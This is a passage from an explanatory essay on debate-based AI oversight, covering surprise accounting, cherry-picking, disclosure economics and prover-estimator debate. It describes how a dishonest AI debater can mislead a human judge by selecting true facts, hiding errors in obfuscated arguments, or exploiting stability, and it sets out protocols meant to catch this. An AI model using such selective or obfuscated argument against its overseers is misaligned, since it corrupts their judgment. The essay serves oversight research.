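| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so 256 TRUE outputs leave 256 × log₂(4/3) bits of surprise. Saying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit because it could just as easily have been an AND.

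Each of the 15 connections in one half has a counterpart in the other. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT. In the other seven, both have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits to the score. They make the halves' outputs differ slightly more often than they would by chance, which raises the final gate's probability of TRUE from 75 to 78.1 percent.

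Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This adds 7 bits to the explanation and completes it. One half is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

Hilton had built the circuit by making one half at random and joining it to a negated copy, so he knew that, barring a fluke, it had no further structure to find. He suggests comparing an explanation's total with how much selection went into producing the fact. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A judge who knew that this circuit had taken only 23 bits of selection could tell that an explanation totaling 107 bits was missing something, but in most debates nobody would know how much selection had been involved.

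Scoring considerations one at a time would also be a mistake. The pattern of NOTs adds 15 bits of length and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so on its own it hardly seems worth mentioning. If someone pointed out the ANDs and ORs first, the halves would still seem unrelated, and the total would rise from 107.25 to 114.25 bits.

### What a list of selected terms costs

Someone could instead explain the circuit by checking its inputs one by one. Each TRUE adds 1 bit to the explanation and removes 1 bit from the remaining surprise, so the total stays at 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 about exhaustive proofs, in which every step seems to work out by coincidence and the result remains as mysterious as before.

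The same accounting exposes simple cherry-picking, such as reporting only the high digits in the sum of twenty. Take a sum of 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no pattern, and suppose the true total is −20. To convince the judge that the total is at least 150, a debater reports 200 of the positive terms. The judge's estimate rises to 200, and the claim looks about 96 percent likely. But each reported term had an even chance of being −1, so the list takes 200 bits to specify. Without the list, the chance of a total of at least 150 is roughly one in a million, or 20 bits of surprise, so the debater has used 200 bits to explain 20.

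No other selection of terms would do better. Learning that an even-chance term is +1 can at most double the probability of the claim, so it never reduces the surprise by more than the 1 bit it adds to the explanation's length. The patterns in Hilton's circuit reduce the surprise by more than they add in length because the default estimate treated the 256 outputs as separate coin flips, although they all come from the same 45 choices of gates and NOTs. An honest debater who can briefly state a common cause therefore scores better than an opponent who can only list separate facts.

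An honest debater who has only separate facts gets no such help. If the total really were 150 with no pattern behind it, the honest side would also have to list terms, with the same penalty for length. ARC accepts a similar result for networks that memorise facts. A lookup table is a good enough explanation of such a network if no other explanation has a lower sum of length and surprise.

The bit counts are also open to dispute. A reader of the copy of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* on the online forum LessWrong argued in a comment that the count for pointing out a gate should also include the bits needed to say which gate. Hilton replied that the 1-bit count depended on a "somewhat arbitrary choice" of which circuits to compare with, and that this problem was unresolved.

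Counting the bits needed to locate the chosen terms would make cherry-picked explanations much longer. There are about 2⁷¹⁷ ways to choose 200 terms from 1,000, so specifying the debater's choice takes up to 717 bits. Specifying the first 200 terms takes hardly any, and specifying one decisive term takes only 10.

### A short selected argument that wins

The left-over surprise must concern a fact the judge already knows. Another reader of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* asked where this fact would come from, since people usually want to test claims they aren't sure of. Hilton suggested starting with samples. If they indicate that a model misbehaves less than once in a million times, one could look for the best explanation of that and use it to estimate how likely misbehaviour is. For example, the best explanation for why the circuit outputs TRUE at least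 99 percent of the time is probably still the 23-bit one, which shows that it always does.

This can fail when the reasons on one side are simpler than those on the other. Suppose the 1,000 terms are now as follows:

- 200 terms are +1 for a single reason, which costs 10 bits.
- 400 terms are −1 for forty separate reasons, each of which covers ten terms and costs 5 bits.
- The other 400 terms have no pattern and cancel out.

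The total is −200. The dishonest debater gives only the reason for the positive terms, which is true, and the estimate becomes +200. The honest debater gives all 41 reasons, at a cost of 210 bits, and the estimate becomes −200. The judge has checked some terms at random and scores each argument by how well it explains them. On average, the totals are:

| Terms checked | No explanation | One reason | All 41 reasons |
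|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 42 | 226 |
| 200 | 200 | 170 | 290 |
| 500 | 500 | 410 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 810 | 610 |

The misleading argument has the best score whenever the judge has checked between 50 and 500 terms. Each of the forty reasons covers only one term in a hundred, so the judge has to check 500 terms before a reason saves the 5 bits it costs. At 200 terms, the judge prefers an argument that puts the total at +200, even though about 120 of the checked terms are −1. (A pollster would notice this and estimate −200, but these estimators don't generalise from samples.)

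A debater could do something similar with a neural network. In ARC's example, one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. An explanation of the later neuron normally assumes that no other neuron cancels the earlier one's effect, unless someone points one out. A debater who knew of such a neuron could leave it out to keep the explanation short. But an opponent could point it out in one sentence, which isn't possible with forty small reasons.

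### Who should notice the selection

The 2024 paper on heuristic estimators left open whether the estimator or a separate measure of quality should catch one-sided lists. Christiano and colleagues suggest surprise accounting as the separate measure. They think it wouldn't stop cherry-picked arguments from skewing the estimates but would help people search for good arguments to give the estimator.

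Searching for an explanation is easier than debate because nobody involved wants a particular answer. ARC proposed starting with a general explanation that has adjustable settings, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of connections in the circuit. A computer would adjust these settings during the network's training to minimize the total surprise. A debater wants to move the estimate, and can choose whichever argument with a good score moves it furthest. A judge could refuse any argument that scores worse than giving no explanation. That would exclude the list of 200 positive terms, but not the single reason that covers 200 terms.

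Making the estimator responsible is difficult too. Christiano and colleagues write their principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors as an equation, in which Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of that set:

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′)

The equation makes sense if Π contains the values of terms 1 to 200, whatever they turn out to be. But if a debater reports whichever terms are positive, the estimate for the patternless sum will predictably rise from 0 to about 500. Correcting for this would require knowing which of these two rules the debater followed.

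### A reply as long as the attack

Instead of trying to detect selection, one could ask whether the honest side can always answer it in a reasonable amount of space. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind. There should be a constant δ such that, for every true statement φ and every argument π⁻ against it, some reply π⁺ satisfies

|π⁺| + log₂(1/Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺)) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ

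The vertical bars mean length in bits, and Ẽ gives the probability of φ after both arguments. The left side is the reply's total surprise, using its length as a rough substitute for how surprising the reply is. The right side is an allowance that grows with the length of the misleading argument.

The allowance includes the length of the statement because some truths are pure coincidences. For example, a statement can spell out 100 random bits, and the one correct statement of this kind starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The allowance also includes the length of π⁻ because a longer list of cherry-picked terms may need a longer answer. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this fully deals with cherry-picking, but thought it quite plausible that some condition of this general kind holds.

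If the condition held, it would help most with claims about enormous numbers of cases. Suppose a circuit with 256 input bits always outputs 1, and this claim takes 10,000 bits to state. Nobody could check all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, but the honest debater would have a reply no longer than about 10,000 bits plus the length of the attack. The judge could therefore set a practical length limit that still allowed this reply.

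However, the condition doesn't ensure that the reply convinces the judge, because it limits only the sum of the reply's length and the remaining doubt. In the patternless sum with a total of −20, after hearing 200 positive terms, the estimator gives the true claim that the total is negative a probability of about one in two trillion, or 41 bits of surprise. The misleading list is at least 200 bits long, so the condition is met even if the honest debater says nothing. A longer list would allow even more doubt.

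A judge would need a stronger guarantee, for example that some reply of similar length brings the probability of the truth back to about one half. In this sum, 200 negative terms would do that. But in the infinite series of 2s and −1s, the honest debater may need two −1s to cancel each 2, so a reply of equal length isn't enough. They also have to find the reply, and the opponent can then attack again.

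### Testing explanations without counting bits

Later work by ARC mostly uses other tests. In 2025, *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. In a random circuit, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros. For n = 20 that is about a million inputs, so a circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

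The conjecture is that there is a fast program for checking explanations of this coincidence. For every circuit with no such inputs, the program accepts some explanation whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit. For 99 percent of random circuits, it accepts no explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle* thus limits the length of an explanation without penalizing each bit. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

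A debater couldn't fool this program on those 99 percent of circuits, however carefully they chose what to present. But the guarantee doesn't cover circuits that an adversary has designed, and the program might accept an explanation for one of these even if the coincidence isn't real.

ARC's matching sampling principle, also from 2025, tests explanations on randomly chosen questions. This would catch the misleading argument about the 1,000 terms with 41 reasons. If the judge picks 200 terms at random and asks for their sum, the answer is about −40. All 41 reasons predict about −40, no explanation predicts 0, and the single reason predicts about +40. Surprise accounting ranked the single reason first on the same number of terms because it counts the terms an argument predicts correctly and ignores the effect on the total. However, the test requires that the judge can calculate the answers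 and that nobody chooses the questions to suit an argument.

The Alignment Research Center also separates what an explanation should supply from what the estimator should calculate. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. The output happens to be 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. The explanation should include the fact that only those ten bits matter, and the estimator can then check the combinations itself. If a debate worked this way, a debater could still conceal a pattern but couldn't choose which of the 1,024 results to report.

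In 2026, ARC suggested that explanations should be compressed descriptions. One relevant measure is sophistication, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes everything about an object except its random details. For the 1,000 terms, the 41 reasons take 210 bits and the patternless terms take another 400. Only the 210 bits would count toward sophistication.

However, a short description can take too long to use. The rules of a few board games, a training method and a random seed are enough to specify AlphaZero, a neural network that learned to play those games without any training data. But turning that description into the network requires repeating the training. ARC's Michael Winer therefore suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He calls these ideas half-baked and says continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red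 flag."

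## A judge who allows for how the evidence was chosen

Surprise accounting scores an argument by its content, but a judge could also consider why the debater chose it. A debater who wants a high estimate will usually present the strongest considerations they have, so the ones they leave out are probably weaker. A judge who knows that the debater was pushing the estimate as high as possible should also take into account that they found nothing stronger. Christiano and colleagues describe this remedy at the end of their 2022 discussion of cherry-picking.

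### The four highest digits

In the sum of twenty digits, the debater who wanted a high total began with 9, 9, 8 and 8. Suppose the debater may show only these four. A judge who takes them at face value keeps the default guess of 4.5 for the other sixteen digits:

9 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 16 × 4.5 = 106

Now suppose the judge knows that the debater calculated all twenty digits and showed the four highest. Two more facts follow:

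- Exactly two of the twenty digits are 9s, since the debater would have shown a third.
- The other eighteen digits lie between 0 and 8, and at least two of them are 8s.

Eighteen random digits between 0 and 8 contain two 8s on average. They contain no 8s with probability 0.12 and exactly one with probability 0.27. The judge can rule out both cases, which raises the expected number of 8s to

(2 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.27) ≈ 2.84

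The remaining 15.16 digits lie between 0 and 7, so they average 3.5. The new estimate is

2 × 9 + 2.84 × 8 + 15.16 × 3.5 ≈ 94

Knowing how the debater chose the digits lowers the estimate by 12, to 94. The true total is 78, so the new estimate is still too high, and the default estimate of 90 was closer. This is because the sixteen hidden digits happen to be unusually low.

The correction can reverse the effect of an argument. If the debater's four highest digits were all 7s, a judge who took them at face value would raise the estimate from 90 to 100, but a judge who knew they were the highest would lower it to about 78, because a list of twenty digits with no 8s or 9s probably has a low total.

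A heuristic estimator can't make this correction, because it sees only the proofs. Three debaters could submit the same four proofs for different reasons:

- One picked four square roots before calculating any digits. The right estimate is then 106.
- One showed the four highest digits, which makes it 94.
- One showed the four lowest. The other sixteen digits must then all be 9s, and the total is 178.

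The estimator has to return the same number each time, a limitation Christiano and colleagues accept. They still think an estimator can describe how the contents of an argument should change someone's beliefs, as long as nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

The debater could supply some of the missing information by proving that none of the other sixteen digits is above 8. The estimator would then guess 4 for each and return 98. But proving this about every hidden digit is nearly as much work as calculating them all. A judge who knows how the debater chose which digits to reveal can infer the same information without a proof.

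### Errors the judge can predict

An estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and this principle helps to explain what goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues modelled it on the martingale property in probability theory, by which someone who expected new information to raise their estimate would have raised it already.

The principle holds if the debater commits to showing the first four digits before calculating them. Over many random lists of twenty digits, the estimate still averages 90 after those four proofs. But the four highest digits add up to 33 on average, compared with 18 for four digits picked blindly. If the debater shows the highest four, a judge who takes them at face value therefore estimates 105 on average, and could have predicted an error of about 15 before the debater said anything. A judge who allows for the selection estimates 90 on average.

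Christiano and colleagues also propose a stronger condition, error orthogonality. It requires that the error in one estimate can't be predicted from another estimate that uses the same arguments or fewer:

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0

Here Y and X are any two quantities, and Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of the set of arguments Π. If the condition failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

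Selection also violates this condition. The face-value estimate is about 22 too high when the four highest digits are all 7s and about 6 too high when they are all 9s. Subtracting 15 every time would correct the average error, but the judge could still predict the remaining error from the digits shown.

Building an estimator around these conditions is difficult. A programmer could satisfy the simpler condition with a trick, by making the estimator recognise questions about its own future estimates and answer with its present one. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete test, which requires the errors to average zero over a chosen distribution of problems. They found an estimator for the permanent of a matrix that passed this test, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. They concluded that this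 approach probably wouldn't work. Applying such a test to a debate would also require knowing how debaters choose their arguments.

### When buyers treat silence as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem in which a seller can hide facts from a buyer but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled or label it with something vague but true, such as "at least six apples".

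Buyers reason that a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so a box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by writing the true number.

Boxes with different numbers of apples can't keep the same label for long. If boxes of 40 and 60 apples had the same label, buyers would pay a price between the values of the two, and the seller of the larger box would earn more by writing "60". This holds even if the buyers have never dealt with the seller and the seller has no competitors. But it requires that the seller can't lie, that buyers can check the label at no cost after the sale, and that they know the seller has counted the apples.

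Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with N pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it, and earns more when the buyer buys more. Milgrom requires the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, which rules out the case where the buyer ignores every report and the salesman has no reason to say anything useful. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. In every equilibrium that remains, the salesman discloses everything relevant, and the buyer assumes that anything concealed is as unfavourable as possible.

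This kind of scepticism can turn a one-sided report into an exact answer. In the sum over the first 10,000 whole numbers, a debater who reported only the positive values moved the estimate to 4,953. But a judge who knows that the debater has calculated every value can conclude that the 5,047 unreported ones are all −1:

4,953 − 5,047 = −94

This is the true total, and the judge didn't need an opposing debater to find it.

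Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only k of the N items. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. The four highest digits are an example. The salesman cherry-picks every time, but the buyer expects this and isn't misled on average. In the proof, Milgrom assumes that the items are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that a more favourable item is always stronger evidence of high quality.

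How much the judge learns from a selection like this depends on how much the items vary. Suppose a debater shows four of the 100 caffeine studies, and all four found a benefit. If the studies differ only in whether they found a benefit, a sceptical judge learns just that at least four did, which was probably never in doubt. Scepticism keeps the judge from being misled, but the judge still learns almost nothing about the other 96 studies.

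Grossman also considers facts that take too long to explain. A doctor can't summarise a contribution to ulcer research for a patient who hasn't been to medical school. A seller can offer a warranty instead, as a lawyer does by charging $10,000 for a win but only $1,000 for a loss. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. A debater could similarly accept a penalty if the conclusion turns out to be false, but this only works if the judge eventually learns whether it was.

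### When an opponent can replace a sceptical judge

Judges may not be sophisticated enough to reason like Grossman's buyers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between informed parties doesn't generally make up for a judge's lack of sophistication or information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

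The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* describes a court case in which both parties have the same information and access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth. If one party prefers the decision that a naive judge would reach with full information, that party can present all the evidence, and the other has nothing to add.

With the twenty digits, the debater who wants a low total can prove every digit, and even a naive judge can then add them up. But this protects the judge only if the debate runs to the end. In an infinite series, neither debater can present everything, so an opponent may not help the judge however long the debate lasts.

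### Two arguments about five facts

If there isn't time to present everything, the judge can still choose the rules of the debate. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) work out the best rules for a small example. Five facts, numbered 1 to 5, each favour one of two debaters, which gives 32 possible combinations. The judge wants to side with whoever is favoured by at least three. Both debaters know all five facts, but the judge can hear only two arguments, and each argument must be a true statement that a particular fact favours the speaker.

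Glazer and Rubinstein count the combinations in which the judge reaches the wrong decision:

| Procedure | How the judge decides | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater makes two arguments | Any two facts are enough to win | 10 |
| One debater makes two arguments | Both facts must come from 1, 2, 3 or both from 4, 5 | 4 |
| Both speak at once, one argument each | Best possible rule | 5 |
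| One speaks, then the other replies | Best possible rule | 3 |

A judge who only counted arguments would do badly with the last procedure. In 30 of the 32 combinations, both debaters have at least one fact to present, so the count is tied at one each. A judge who broke these ties by tossing a coin would make 15 mistakes on average, barely fewer than the 16 expected from guessing without a debate.

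The best rule instead specifies which replies count:

| First debater's fact | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first debater presents fact 2 and the second can't reply with fact 3 or fact 5, both of those facts must also favour the first debater, who therefore has at least three. The judge has learned about three facts from one argument and the lack of a good reply. The rule gives the wrong result in only three cases. The first debater wins wrongly when only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, are in their favour, and loses wrongly when only facts 1, 3 and 5 are.

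Under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 defeats the other, even though all five facts are independent and carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule for this problem has such a pair.

People seem to judge some replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities. An opponent shows that it has got worse in Bangkok, and the students have time to name only one city where it has improved. Half chose Manila, while at most 21 percent chose each of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Another 62 students got the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, and 78 percent of them chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take the choice of a more distant city as an admission that the speaker had no closer one.

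These everyday rules can be much less accurate than the best one. When two of the five cities are in the Far East and three are elsewhere, a judge who requires a reply from the same region makes seven mistakes. The judge could reduce that to four by letting one debater speak and asking for two cities from the same region.

The judge can also list the facts in order before the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker may present only one item. The best rule treats a speaker's choice of the fifth item on the list as an admission that the first four are unfavourable. In a sum of ±1s, a debater who wants a high total and shows that the fifth term is +1 would therefore move the estimate to 1 − 4 = −3.

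In all these debates, the speakers can only present facts. If the first debater may also make a claim without proving it, the judge can avoid every mistake. The first debater lists three facts as favourable, and the second wins only by showing that one of them isn't. For the caffeine question, a debater who says that most of the 100 studies found a benefit would have to list 51 of them. Only 40 did, so at least 11 of the listed studies found no benefit, and the opponent needs to point to just one of these.

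### What the judge has to know

A debater can list 51 of 100 studies only if both sides agree on which 100 studies count. Milgrom's full-disclosure result similarly assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, as if the buyer could check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests studying a salesman who has a random, unverifiable number of items to report, but doesn't pursue the idea.

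The digits show why this number matters. Suppose the four highest digits are again 9, 9, 8 and 8, but the sum has 10, 20 or 40 digits:

| Digits in the sum | Default estimate | Four digits at face value | Knowing they are the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 61 | 56 |
| 20 | 90 | 106 | 94 |
| 40 | 180 | 196 | 171 |

The same four digits should raise a judge's estimate if there are ten digits in total and lower it if there are forty. A judge who doesn't know the total can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

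The judge also needs to know how many digits the debater has calculated. If the debater calculated only ten of the twenty and showed the four highest of those, the right estimate is 101 instead of 94. With ordinary evidence, the judge may also not know how strong a typical consideration is, whereas random digits have known probabilities.

Grossman's apples become harder to sell honestly when buyers don't know whether the seller has counted them. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, but only half of the sellers have counted, and the others have to leave their boxes unlabelled. Sellers with a low count can now pretend that they haven't counted. If buyers value an unlabelled box at v apples, any seller who has counted fewer than v will leave off the label, so v has to satisfy

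v = (50 + (v/100) × (v/2)) / (1 + v/100)

An unlabelled box is worth about 41 apples, so a seller who knows that a box is empty can leave it unlabelled and sell it for that price. Even if 90 percent of sellers have counted their apples, an unlabelled box is worth about 24.

*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) studies a judge who can check each argument but doesn't know how many exist. The judge consults one expert, who is either honest and reports everything or wants a particular option to win. The biased expert exaggerates the case for that option but usually includes some arguments against it, because an honest expert would rarely have only favourable ones. A balanced-looking report is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Dziuda gives the example of an advertisement for dBase IV stating that the software cost more and handled errors worse than its competitors.

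A judge who knows which option a biased expert would favour should usually count only the arguments for that option. Biased and unbiased experts both report all of those, but the judge can't tell from the number of opposing arguments reported how many the expert has hidden. When the bias could go either way, the judge should ignore a short report. Dziuda also finds that a judge who suspects bias may do better with a less informed expert, because the judge can more easily guess how many arguments that expert has seen.

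Debate avoids one of these difficulties, because the judge assigns the sides and knows what each debater wants. Dziuda points out that Milgrom and Roberts's result can also hold when the number of considerations is unknown, provided the two experts want exactly opposite outcomes. But each side still has to know the relevant evidence and have time to present it. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Hyun Song Shin in which two parties to a dispute may have seen different evidence. In one equilibrium, each party reports only the evidence that helps it, so evidence known only to the party it would hurt stays hidden.

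Scepticism can also cause large errors when a debater has hidden nothing. Suppose a debater has calculated a random 9,000 of the 10,000 values in the earlier sum and reports all of the roughly 4,458 positive ones. A judge who believes that the debater has calculated every value will assume that the other 5,542 are −1 and estimate a total of about −1,084. That is about 990 too low, whereas the default estimate of 0 was off by only 94.

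## Prover-estimator debate: putting probabilities on every subclaim

Allowing for how debaters choose their evidence doesn't help a judge with an obfuscated argument, which has a false step that neither debater can find. In most forms of debate, the opponent has to point to that step or lose. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025, corrected July 2026). One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and the prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

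### Written-out arguments and planted questions

The same three researchers had earlier proposed doubly-efficient debate, which prevents hidden errors by making one debater write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning and gives an AI system a plan: find the studies, keep the randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, drop any with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Alice, the first debater, carries out the plan and records every step. Bob, the second, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a human checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the plan requires, even if the other debater has far more.

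An AI system may answer a question quickly using shortcuts it learned from a vast amount of data, but an argument in steps that a human could check might be as long as that data. Alice could save work by writing a short argument and expanding only the steps Bob disputes, but she can then hide an error where Bob can't find it.

One idea for preventing this was to let Bob plant test questions. Suppose Alice says she has searched many ranges of numbers and none contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. If the copy claims to know and is wrong, Bob can prove it, because he knows the factors. But Bob can't always create a question he knows the answer to. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, for example, nobody can feasibly produce even one solved example.

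A reader also asked why the copy couldn't just answer "I don't know". The researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the planted question were about as hard as the real one, and that they didn't know how to make that condition precise. They dropped the idea and used the estimator instead.

### Rounds and rewards

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They agree in advance on a rule, such as a majority vote, for getting from the answers to the subclaims to the answer to the claim. The debate then goes as follows:

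1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives every subclaim a probability. He can also say how the subclaims depend on each other.
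4. Another random draw uses these probabilities to pick an answer for each subclaim, and the rule turns the answers into a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. If Alice bet "too low", she earns this number minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she bet "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and "about right" earns nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
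6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the human's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The bets in the middle rounds test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, and the final bet tests whether they match the human's judgment. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so catching Bob late in the debate makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

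For example, suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming that none of 100 ranges contains its smaller factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which.

Instead of picking one, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 99 percent and add that exactly one is false. If he treated them as independent, his figures would imply a 37 percent chance that all 100 are true, and Alice could win her bet that he had underestimated her claim. Alice has to pick a range and bet. If she bets that 99 percent is too low, she wins 0.01 units 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 units the other time, which averages to zero, as does betting the other way. She can split the range again, but that only lowers Bob's doubt about each new subclaim to about 1 in 10,000. To profit, she would have to know something about the factor's location that Bob doesn't.

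### Stability

Bob can also hurt an honest prover by doubting every subclaim a little. If a sound proof has 100 steps that must all be right, a dishonest Bob can deny the conclusion while doubting each step by only 1 percent. Alice can show that he is wrong about any step she picks, but she gets almost no reward for it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only a little. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most a small amount ε, the conclusion's probability should be off by at most ρ × ε, where ρ is the stability constant and lower values are better.

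Suppose a drug works if most of 60 studies are sound and found a benefit, and Alice correctly says that 40 of them qualify. At least 10 of those 40, or a quarter, would have to fail to overturn the conclusion. Bob says there is a 40 percent chance that 10 of them have failed, but he doesn't know which. He then doubts each study by only 40 × 1/4 = 10 percent, but the conclusion by 40 percent. His doubt about the conclusion can't be more than four times his doubt about each study, so ρ = 4.

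The constant depends on how close the vote is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for published papers and gives a case where 50 of 99 papers support a claim and losing one of them would overturn it.

| Argument | Subclaims that must fail to overturn it | Stability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies are favourable | 10 of 40 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers are favourable | 1 of 50 | 50 |
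| A proof with 60 necessary steps | 1 of 60 | 60 |

The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a stable argument as one where someone who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability should believe the conclusion with, say, 95 percent. This is reasonable for the drug if the studies fail independently, since the chance that 10 or more of the 40 fail is then below 1 percent. But Bob can say that they fail together, as in the example above, and lower the conclusion's probability to 60 percent.

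The original definition did not cover this case because it limited Bob's error on each subclaim separately for every possible set of answers to the earlier ones. It also required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the claim, which no argument can guarantee if its subclaims might all fail together. The corrected definition uses the overall probability Bob gives each subclaim and lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at every level. The stakes must therefore also grow by a factor of ρ each round, which makes the opening reward smaller.

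With ρ = 4 and one level of subclaims, the opening reward is 1/16, the stake for the first bet is 1/4 and the stake for the last is 1. Suppose Alice is right that the drug works. If Bob agrees, she earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If he instead gives her claim a probability of 20 percent, her average opening reward falls to 0.0125, but Bob then has to choose between two losses:

- If he is honest about the studies, they imply that the drug works. Alice wins her bet that 20 percent was too low and earns 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2.
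- If he makes the studies fit his 20 percent, he has to doubt each favourable one by 20 percent. Alice picks one, the human confirms it, and she again earns 0.2.

Either way, Bob gives up 0.2 to save 0.05.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers separately. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by playing honestly, however much computing power Bob has. Here d is the number of times she splits a claim.

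The theorem implies that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff over many questions to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share she answers correctly. If she gets a tenth of them wrong, she loses about a tenth of what she could have earned. This bound doesn't require stability, so although an unstable argument may make an honest prover lose the debate, it doesn't help a dishonest one. If training maximizes Alice's payoff against a Bob who adapts to her, she should end up answering nearly every question correctly.

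The protocol saves work when ρ is smaller than the number of subclaims. With three levels of 60 subclaims, the full argument has 60³ = 216,000 claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, an honest Alice's payoff is 1/256, which is small but large enough to learn from. A proof with 60 necessary steps at every level has ρ = 60, so the protocol saves nothing.

The computing power Bob needs is a more serious limitation. It is only modestly more than Alice's as the questions get longer, but it grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, because he has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and 60 have about 10¹⁸, and the bound in the theorem grows at least with the square of the number of combinations. The drug example is therefore far too large for the guarantee to have any practical value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know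 whether Bob needs this much computing power.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has. Ordinary training would have to find him without those answers.

### Random checks instead of probabilities

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, proposed a simpler protocol that avoids this drawback. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim herself. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once if its sensitivity constant is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

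In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 40 studies that Alice calls favourable. If her conclusion is false, at least 10 of the 40 must be wrong, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim. Over three levels the chance is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a false answer 95 percent of the time. Bob doesn't need to know whether any particular study is sound. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is best whatever the other debater does.

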